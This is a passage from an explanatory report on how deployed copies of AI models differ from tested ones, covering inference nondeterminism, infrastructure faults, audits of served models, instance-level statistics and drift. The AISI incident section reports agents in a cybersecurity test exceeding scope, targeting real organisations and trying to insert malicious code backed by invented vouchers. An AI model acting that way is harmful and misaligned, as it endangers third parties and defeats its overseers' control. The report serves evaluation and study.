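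- If the machine adds from left to right, 12.3 + 0.04 gives 12.34, which it rounds to 12.3. The same happens with each remaining term, and the total is 12.3.
- If it adds the four small terms first, they come to 0.16. Then 12.3 + 0.16 gives 12.46, which it rounds to 12.5.

If candidate B scores 12.4, the software selects B in the first case and A in the second, even at temperature zero, and the two answers can diverge from there.

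Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, explains how the load on a server changes the order in which numbers are added. With a large batch, each core of the chip can do the whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one request's sum between several cores and add up the parts at the end. A server that receives exactly the same batch twice will produce exactly the same results. The operations that generate text don't depend on which core finishes first, though many engineers had blamed this for the differences. Results vary because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control.

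To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

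Both birthplaces are correct, and many such differences are probably just as harmless. When Thinking Machines rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests on a smaller model.

### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and found three overlapping faults in its infrastructure.

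| Fault | Models | Began | Anthropic's remedy | Amazon's and Google's platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September | Affected at much lower rates |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rolled back 2 September | Unaffected |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed); Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 (possible) | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Unaffected |

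The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more of them to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

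The share of users affected, 30%, is higher than the share of requests because each user sends many requests. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. By itself, stickiness lowers the share of users affected, since it concentrates the same number of misrouted requests on fewer people.

Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations of five requests, and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If the router chooses a server for each request, about 331 users will have at least one misrouted request, averaging 1.2 each. If it chooses once per conversation, about 77 users will be affected, averaging 5.2 each. Sticky routing therefore explains why some users were affected much more than others.

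The rates also differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Even in the worst hour, a tester using Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. An optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code.

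The third fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed token probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler for the TPUs moved some steps to 32 bits. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic found a symptom of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

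Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty server could still produce a correct final answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also varied by platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

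Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally gets 80% on a 500-question test. If 0.8% of the questions go to a wrong server and the model fails all of them, the expected score falls by only about 0.6 points, which is less than the test's standard error of about 1.8 points. An evaluation also can't detect misrouting unless its questions pass through the live router. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders have only the company's word for this.

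### When the product changes and the API does not

Users of Claude Code complained again in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
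- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed this on 20 April.

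Anthropic says its API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the models, was not affected. Daily checks of Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore have found no change, even though Claude Code users had a worse product because the configuration around the same weights had changed.

Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new instruction. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The reasoning bug was harder to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version it gives the public.

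A system prompt can also change without the company's approval. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, received a version with an altered system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

### What audits of served models have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether companies that offered Meta's open Llama models were really serving the published weights. They collected one sample of answers from the weights themselves and another from each company's service, with an average of ten answers per prompt. They then compared answers to the same prompt position by position and counted the matches. Their measure of distance is

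average matches within the reference sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the samples.

If two answers from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different samples match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether 6 is more than chance would produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

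In simulations with known changes, such as quantization, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the audit, Gao and colleagues accepted either precision as faithful and flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). The endpoints belonged to nine companies, only two of which had disclosed optimizations that alter the output. Perplexity failed every test. On one task, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang discloses in the paper that he is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues state that no audited company saw the results before publication.

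A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a coding task, the distance between two services' answer distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The test detects a change in the distribution of answers, so the tester has to check separately whether the change does harm.

Later tests need fewer answers from the service. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs one answer per prompt. The tester ranks it against a set of answers, typically 100, from a local copy of the reference model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests like this, which compare distributions, with checks that use a shared random seed, the number that determines the sampling draws. With the seed and the weights, a checker can repeat the draws and compare individual tokens.

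In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring cheap enough to run every hour. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record the probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

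It is unknown how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace reported probabilities, so their 2026 method uses only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens tie or nearly tie for first place at temperature zero, like candidates A and B in the sum above. An unchanged model produces both tokens over repeated requests, but a tiny change to the weights can make it produce only one. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints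 daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the redirected Mistral model.

Resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls shadow APIs, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and audited three. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

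Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed and three more deviated substantially. The researchers stress that a match with another model is evidence of substitution, not proof, and that an endpoint that passes one day may fail the next. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than on the official service and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a paper that tests a model through a reseller could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

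*KBF* (2026) reports a fingerprinting method that detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 commercial endpoints. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models, but with so few checks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% (the 95% upper bound). The researchers also chose the substitutions themselves, and a provider that wants to deceive auditors has other options. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several, such as replacing the model on only a random share of requests, or recognising benchmark questions and sending those to the genuine model.

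### Checks for a customer

A customer should request a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, and record the provider and the date with each result. Using a snapshot avoids unexpected changes when the provider points an alias to a different version. It doesn't protect against server faults, such as those in August 2025, when every misrouted request had specified Sonnet 4 by name.

Reference prompts can reveal a change that the provider has not announced. The customer sends the same prompts at regular intervals, starting in the week of the original test, and compares the answers with the first set. To limit costs, the office could check a few one-token prompts every hour and rerun Harrow 3 on the 3,000 folders only when the answers change.

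But a small set of prompts will usually miss a fault that affects little of the traffic. Five prompts sent three times a day make 15 requests, so if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, one would reach a wrong server about every eight days, and a single odd answer would probably not trigger the alarm. One-token answers also can't detect faults that appear only later in a conversation, such as the Claude Code bug after an idle hour. The office should therefore include some complete folder tasks. It should start each one in a new conversation, because sticky routing may send all the messages in one conversation to the same server. An alarm also doesn't show whether the weights or the hardware changed.

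A customer running a two-sample test needs a trustworthy reference. If the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can run them and compare the answers with the service's. For closed weights, the only reference is usually the same service at an earlier date, and that comparison won't reveal a fault that was there from the start. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a test with a power of 77% misses nearly a quarter of real changes and covers only the kinds of prompt that the customer tried.

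### Checks for a developer

A developer can check its copies directly by sending the same prompts to every group of servers and every type of chip, and comparing the answers with those from a reference copy. If it also fixes the order of additions, as Thinking Machines did, copies on the same chips and software should produce identical text at temperature zero. A single mismatch is then evidence of a fault, without any statistics. The comparison misses faults that all the copies share. The developer also can't expect identical text from different types of chip, which may round differently even when they work properly. If the prompts go straight to the servers, the comparison also misses faults in the router.

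The developer can also attach an identifier to each response that records the configuration that produced it, including the snapshot, numerical precision, chip, software version, server group, system prompt and effort setting. The identifier could record the weights as a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file that will almost certainly change if any number in the file does. Anthropic says that in August 2025 it had no clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes. If each complaint had come with such an identifier, engineers could have sorted the complaints by server group and looked for a pattern. Since an instance can move between machines in the middle of an answer, the developer needs to log every move as well as every request.

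An identifier is only as reliable as the process that writes it. If the software copies the label from a deployment plan, a misconfigured server will carry the same label as a correct one. Customers also can't check that the label belongs to the machine that answered, a link that Zhang and colleagues call "model provenance integrity". Some chips can attest to the program they are running, and cryptographic methods can prove that an answer came from particular weights. But as Chauvin and colleagues note, such a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chat. A hash of the weights is much quicker to check, but it doesn't cover the software around them, so the servers that put Thai characters into English answers would presumably have passed this check.

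## Measuring how instances of one model differ

Suppose the office has confirmed that every copy of Harrow 3 uses the tested weights and the tested software. Two instances can still treat the same folder differently, because each has its own context and its own random draws. To find out how much they differ, a tester can treat each measurement as a sum of three parts:

measurement = average over all instances + this instance's deviation + this answer's deviation.

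Suppose many instances of Harrow 3 estimate the chance that a file is a duplicate. The average across instances is 70%, but one instance averages 80%, and its individual answers vary around that figure. A tester who sees only one answer from that instance, 85%, cannot tell how much of the extra 15 points comes from the instance and how much from the variation among its answers. To separate the two, the tester needs several answers from each of several instances.

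### Where the differences come from

| Source of difference | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Give many instances an identical context and compare their outputs |
| Early reasoning | Stop several instances after they have reasoned for a while, and sample several continuations from each |
| Context | Give groups of instances different instructions, documents or histories, with several instances in each group |
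| Memory | Compare instances that load saved notes with instances that start without them |
| Drift | Ask the same question at fixed points in long conversations |

To measure the effect of randomness on coding agents, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. They ran each combination of model, scaffold and temperature through the tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at temperature zero, for the reasons given under "Checking that running copies match what was tested".

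Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Even the choice of which file to open first can lead to quite different repairs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, shows the same pattern. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, where an agent makes more decisions and an early difference has more time to grow.

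Memory can make separate instances err in the same way. Many scaffolds save notes at the end of one conversation and load them into the next. If Harrow 3 once wrongly noted that a folder called "Old invoices" is safe to empty, every later run that loads the note starts with the same mistake. Thirty such runs may be little better evidence than one run of how often the agent makes mistakes elsewhere, so the tester should group runs by the notes they loaded.

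Someone who reads one answer at a time will rarely notice these differences. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models, many of whom routinely sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. People with less practice often don't do this. In an earlier study cited in the paper, users stopped revising a prompt once it had produced the behaviour they wanted a single time, or gave up on a promising prompt after one failure.

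### Beliefs of the model and beliefs of the instance

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate what instances share from what differs between them. Smolin and Wilder first asked whether it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a model at all. They used three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher average outcome than another. For each of 500 cases of each kind, they gave each of nine models 16 prompts. In three prompts they asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

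Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. One prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another was a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. An agent that holds a definite degree of belief and cares only about expected value should answer all three the same way.

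Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's degree of belief about each case is a single hidden number z between 0 and 1. The probability of a yes to decision j rises with z:

logit P(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). They estimate z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability was enough to achieve over 90% of the best models' predictive performance above chance. Weaker models were less predictable, and their stated probabilities were a poorer guide to their decisions.

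To find out whether the beliefs belonged to the model or to the instance, Smolin and Wilder selected 30 cases of each kind and two models of different ability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had the model reason about a case in words, without asking it for a number, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, which they call prefixes. From each prefix they then asked for a probability five times, independently. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model and kind of question. (Strictly, an instance that receives five separate continuations becomes five instances, which share everything up to that point.)

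All the prefixes for a case started from the same facts, so they differed only because of random sampling. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this mattered with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance between prefixes and σ_w² is the variance among answers from the same prefix. ρ would be 0 if the prefix made no difference and 1 if answers differed only between prefixes. In the experiment, ρ was typically about 0.5, so about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between prefixes.

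Suppose the answers about one patient average 30%. The average for each prefix varies around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the answers from each prefix vary around that prefix's average with the same standard deviation. Both variances are therefore 100, so ρ = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. One instance may have reasoned its way to about 45% and keep answering near that figure, while another with the same patient record stays near 20%.

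In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 prefixes per case and put all 16 prompts to each. They used the three reports of likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa. Evidence from a different prefix for the same case typically had some predictive value, but evidence from the same prefix usually predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin.

These results give some support both to attributing beliefs to the model and to attributing them to a single instance. "Given this record, the model puts the chance of kidney disease at about 30%" describes the average over instances and better predicts what a new instance will do, while "This instance puts it at 45%" better predicts how the same conversation will continue.

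The difference matters for tests of deception, because an agent deceives only if it says something it doesn't believe. Suppose an agent playing Werewolf tells the others that Jamie is probably a werewolf. A tester then asks a fresh instance how likely that is, and it answers 30%. The first agent may have lied, or its reasoning may have led it to an estimate of 60%. To find out, the tester should ask the question in a copy of the first agent's conversation, taken just before it made the claim.

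The figure of 0.5 may not apply to other models or tests. It comes from two models, neither a leading one in late 2026, and from questions with two possible answers. It also depends on where the testers divide the conversation. ρ would probably be close to zero for a one-word prefix and close to one for a prefix that ended with a stated probability. The final prompt also asked the model to reason before giving its number, so answers from the same prefix could diverge further.

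Evidence from other prefixes could also be predictive for a simpler reason than a shared belief. Any competent reader of the record will put the risk higher for an old patient with diabetes than for a healthy young adult, so one instance's report helps predict another's decision. Smolin and Wilder compared prefixes only within the same model. If reports from an unrelated model predicted the decisions equally well, what the instances share would come more from the evidence in the record than from this model's weights.

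### Error bars and the choice between more instances and more answers

Answers from the same instance partly repeat one another, so they carry less information than answers from separate instances. If each instance gives m answers, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five answers per prefix and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Smolin and Wilder's 25 answers about one case therefore provide about as much information as 8 independent answers (25/3 ≈ 8.3).

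The formula follows from the two variances. With n instances and m answers from each, the variance of the average is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm). More answers from the same instances reduce only the second term, while more instances reduce both. In the example with two standard deviations of 10 points, 25 answers can give very different precision:

| How the tester collects 25 answers | Standard error of the average | Equivalent number of independent answers |
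|---|---|---|
| 25 instances, one answer each | 2.8 points | 25 |
| 5 instances, five answers each | 4.9 points | 8.3 |
| 1 instance, 25 answers | 10.2 points | 1.9 |

The last design is especially misleading because the tester has no sign of the problem. The answers from that one instance have a standard deviation of only 10 points, which suggests a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points, a fifth of the true figure. With several instances, the tester can avoid the mistake by averaging each instance's answers and calculating the standard error from those averages. Five averages are few, so a 95% interval should extend 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2.

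For a fixed number of answers, then, it is best to use as many instances as possible and ask each one once. But a new instance may cost much more than another answer from an existing one. If it costs c₁ to bring an instance to the point of the question and c₂ to get each answer, the most efficient number of answers per instance is

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens before it reaches the question and 2,000 tokens in each answer, and cost is proportional to tokens. With ρ = 0.5, the best number of answers per instance is √25 = 5. Whatever the costs, the tester needs at least two answers from some instances to estimate ρ. If the tester wants to know about one particular instance, such as an agent about to move a company's money, the whole budget should go to that instance.

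The same arithmetic applies when the groups are tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked most of their agents each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents, 64 times. They found intraclass correlations between about 0.50 and 0.71. At ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 38.8, so 3,200 answers give about as much information about the agent's success on questions of this kind as one answer to each of 82 different questions. One of the paper's formulas for the standard error assumes that all the answers are independent, and would give an error bar about six times too narrow here. Another avoids this problem by separating the variance between questions from the variance within them.

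Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation (ρ) as good because it means the agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task. When the groups being compared are instances, a high ρ means a user's results depend heavily on which instance they get. A report that gives an intraclass correlation should therefore specify the groups.

A claim about new questions needs a wider error bar than one about the questions tested, as noted under "Naming the tested object in an evaluation report". In the coding results, Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold solved an average of 63.5% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes. Averaging ten passes reduces the standard error from 1.1 to about 0.35 points for a claim about these tasks, but only from about 2.2 to 1.9 points for a claim about new tasks of the same kind.

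Randomness between passes is the main obstacle to comparing two agents on the same tasks. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single passes by two equally good agents will differ by more than 3 points about 16% of the time. A tester would need nine or ten passes with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

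### Drift over long conversations

An instance can also change during its own run. *SPASM* (2026) measures this in simulated characters as they converse. The tester asks a character about its concerns, emotions and motives before the conversation starts, and repeats the questions at intervals. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift at a given turn is the cosine distance between the new answer's embedding and the original's, which is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

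Some of this distance comes from random sampling, because even an unchanged character would word its answers differently each time. The tester should therefore ask the opening questions several times, in separate copies of the conversation, and count as drift only the distance beyond what is usual between those answers. The tester should also ask the later questions in a copy, so that they don't affect the original conversation.

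*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations for drift during long coding sessions. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. In sessions of up to 1,500 steps, some models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Condensing the earlier conversation, as many scaffolds do to save space, did not reliably undo the drift. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens brought all 23 models back towards the assistant's usual manner.

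*The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu and colleagues mapped the 275 roles described earlier, found drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. This does not necessarily conflict with *ContextEcho*, because Lu and colleagues tracked the internal activity of three open models through conversations, whereas *ContextEcho* measured the outward behaviour of many models over long agent sessions. *ContextEcho* also gave models transcripts that another model had written, and it did not test all 23 models on sessions of their own, so some of the drift it found may come from a model imitating the style of the earlier text.

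The cause of drift is still uncertain. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with each other. They suggested that the system prompt loses influence as the rest of the context grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that a tendency to please the user may make drift worse.

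Instances can drift in the same way. If they all become more casual at about the same rate, the change is a property of the configuration, and a tester can predict it from the length of the conversation. But if only some instances drift, the variance between instances, σ_b², grows with every turn. Testers should therefore compare instances at the same turn, and should not use results from ten-turn conversations to make claims about thousand-turn ones.

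### One percent of actions or one percent of instances

The same average error rate can come from errors spread across all instances or concentrated in a few. Suppose 1% of all actions are bad, and each instance takes 100 actions. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of instances err at least once, by the formula in "Deciding what a capability or safety claim is about". If instead 1% of instances err on every action and the rest never err, only 1% err at least once. ρ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

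Most real agents probably fall in between, and even a small ρ greatly reduces the share of instances that err at least once. If instances' error rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary between groups, that share falls from 63% at ρ = 0 to about 21% at ρ = 0.1 and 5% at ρ = 0.5.

The two extremes call for different precautions. If a few instances are bad throughout, an office can check an agent's first actions and stop it if any are wrong. If every instance errs occasionally, an agent that starts well can still err later, and replacing one that has made a mistake doesn't prevent the next mistake. The office then has to check individual actions or make them reversible.

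The right test depends on whether errors occur independently across actions or come from a few bad instances. Suppose a tester watches 100 instances take 100 actions each and sees no errors. If the actions are independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.03%. If bad instances err every time, the tester effectively has only 100 observations, and up to 3% of instances could be bad. Even if 1% of instances were bad, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 was. Watching 10,000 instances take one action each, with no errors, would give a bound of 0.03% on the overall error rate in both cases.

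AISI's *Incident Report* contains a case where errors were unevenly distributed. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had open internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. AISI later identified 19 actions in which agents went beyond the test's scope and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

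| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. The number of actions alone doesn't show how many runs were affected, or whether the actions came from one agent's persistence or a tendency that many instances share. AISI attributes most of them to a single sustained line of activity by "one agent (Mythos 5)". But each of the nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one action, so no single run can have contained more than nine of the 19. The phrase "one agent" therefore seems to cover several runs, and may simply mean the model.

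These numbers are best reported as counts, because a percentage with an ordinary error bar would suggest that each model has a stable rate, which the runs can't establish. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent (see "Making claims about instances that communicate"). AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

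### Why similar copies can fail together

Separate instances can also give very similar answers. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, most of the biographies were about someone called Elara.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of sameness in more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended queries, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the responses. For 79% of the pairs of model and query, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Responses from different models were also alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. In a separate analysis of 42 models, average similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers,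 and 0.837 for the rest.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues reported that responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

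Nobody yet knows whether people would give more varied answers than models to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. They still found that models often gave similar answers. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river.

Instances this similar can still have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, because ρ measures the share of the variation that is between prefixes, not the size of the variation. If all the instances put a patient's risk between 30% and 34%, they agree for most purposes, but half of that small variation may still be between prefixes.

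Similarity between instances is dangerous when an organisation relies on one to catch another's mistakes. Devstral-2 failed 36.5% of single attempts at the coding tasks. If its failures had been independent, five attempts at a task would all have failed only 0.6% of the time (0.365⁵). In fact, all five failed on 23.8% of the tasks, because some tasks were too hard for nearly every instance. Anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the chance of five failures by a factor of almost 40.

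The same thing can happen when one copy reviews another's work. If each copy errs on a proportion p of the tasks, and ρ is the intraclass correlation with tasks as the groups, the chance that both err on the same task is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two copies each err on 1% of tasks (p = 1%) and their errors are independent, both err on 1 task in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both err on about 1 task in 200.

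Shared errors can also happen all at once. If Harrow 3 wrongly deletes five files a day on average, it may be making a few scattered mistakes each day, or every instance may be mishandling one rare kind of folder. Suppose an update to the office's scanning software creates such folders on one day in a thousand, and the agent wrongly deletes 5,000 files that day and none on the others. The average is still five a day, but that day's losses would exceed the office's daily limit.

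Giving the copies different prompts may help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the most predictable metaphor, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Using a different model as the reviewer is probably better. Because models are similar to one another, the office has reason to test this first, by giving the worker and the reviewer the same 3,000 folders and counting those on which both err. If each errs on 1% of folders, both would err on about 0.3 folders on average if their errors were independent, and on about 15 if the correlation between their errors were ρ = 0.5.

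## Making claims about instances that communicate

An office can learn how often both the worker and the reviewer err by giving them the same folders separately. In use, however, the reviewer reads what the worker wrote. If the worker says that a folder contains only duplicates, the reviewer may accept this and approve a deletion that it would have rejected on its own.

Two instances communicate when one's output enters the other's context. This can happen through a message, a shared file, a web page that both can edit or, as in AISI's 122 runs, accounts that an earlier agent left behind. A message from another instance can change an instance's behaviour as much as a user's instruction can.

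Suppose that the office's folder agents record their decisions in a shared log, and that each wrong deletion leads other instances to make R further wrong deletions on average. If R is below 1, each original mistake results in an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) wrong deletions, including itself. If the agents make five original mistakes a day, the office loses ten files a day when R = 0.5 and 50 when R = 0.9. At £20 a file, losing 50 files costs £1,000, twice the office's daily limit of £500. If R is 1 or more, the mistakes can keep spreading until the agents run out of folders or somebody stops them. Testing instances in isolation sets R to zero by design, so it cannot measure R in use, however many runs the test includes.

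### A bias that appears after contact

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of identical models under controlled conditions. The agents played the naming game, in which two agents drawn at random each choose a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see its last five rounds, including its partners' choices, but the prompt does not mention that it belongs to a group.

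In most groups, 24 agents chose from a list of ten letters. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of every model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. If 24 independent agents chose at random between just two letters, they would all pick the same one about once in 8 million attempts.

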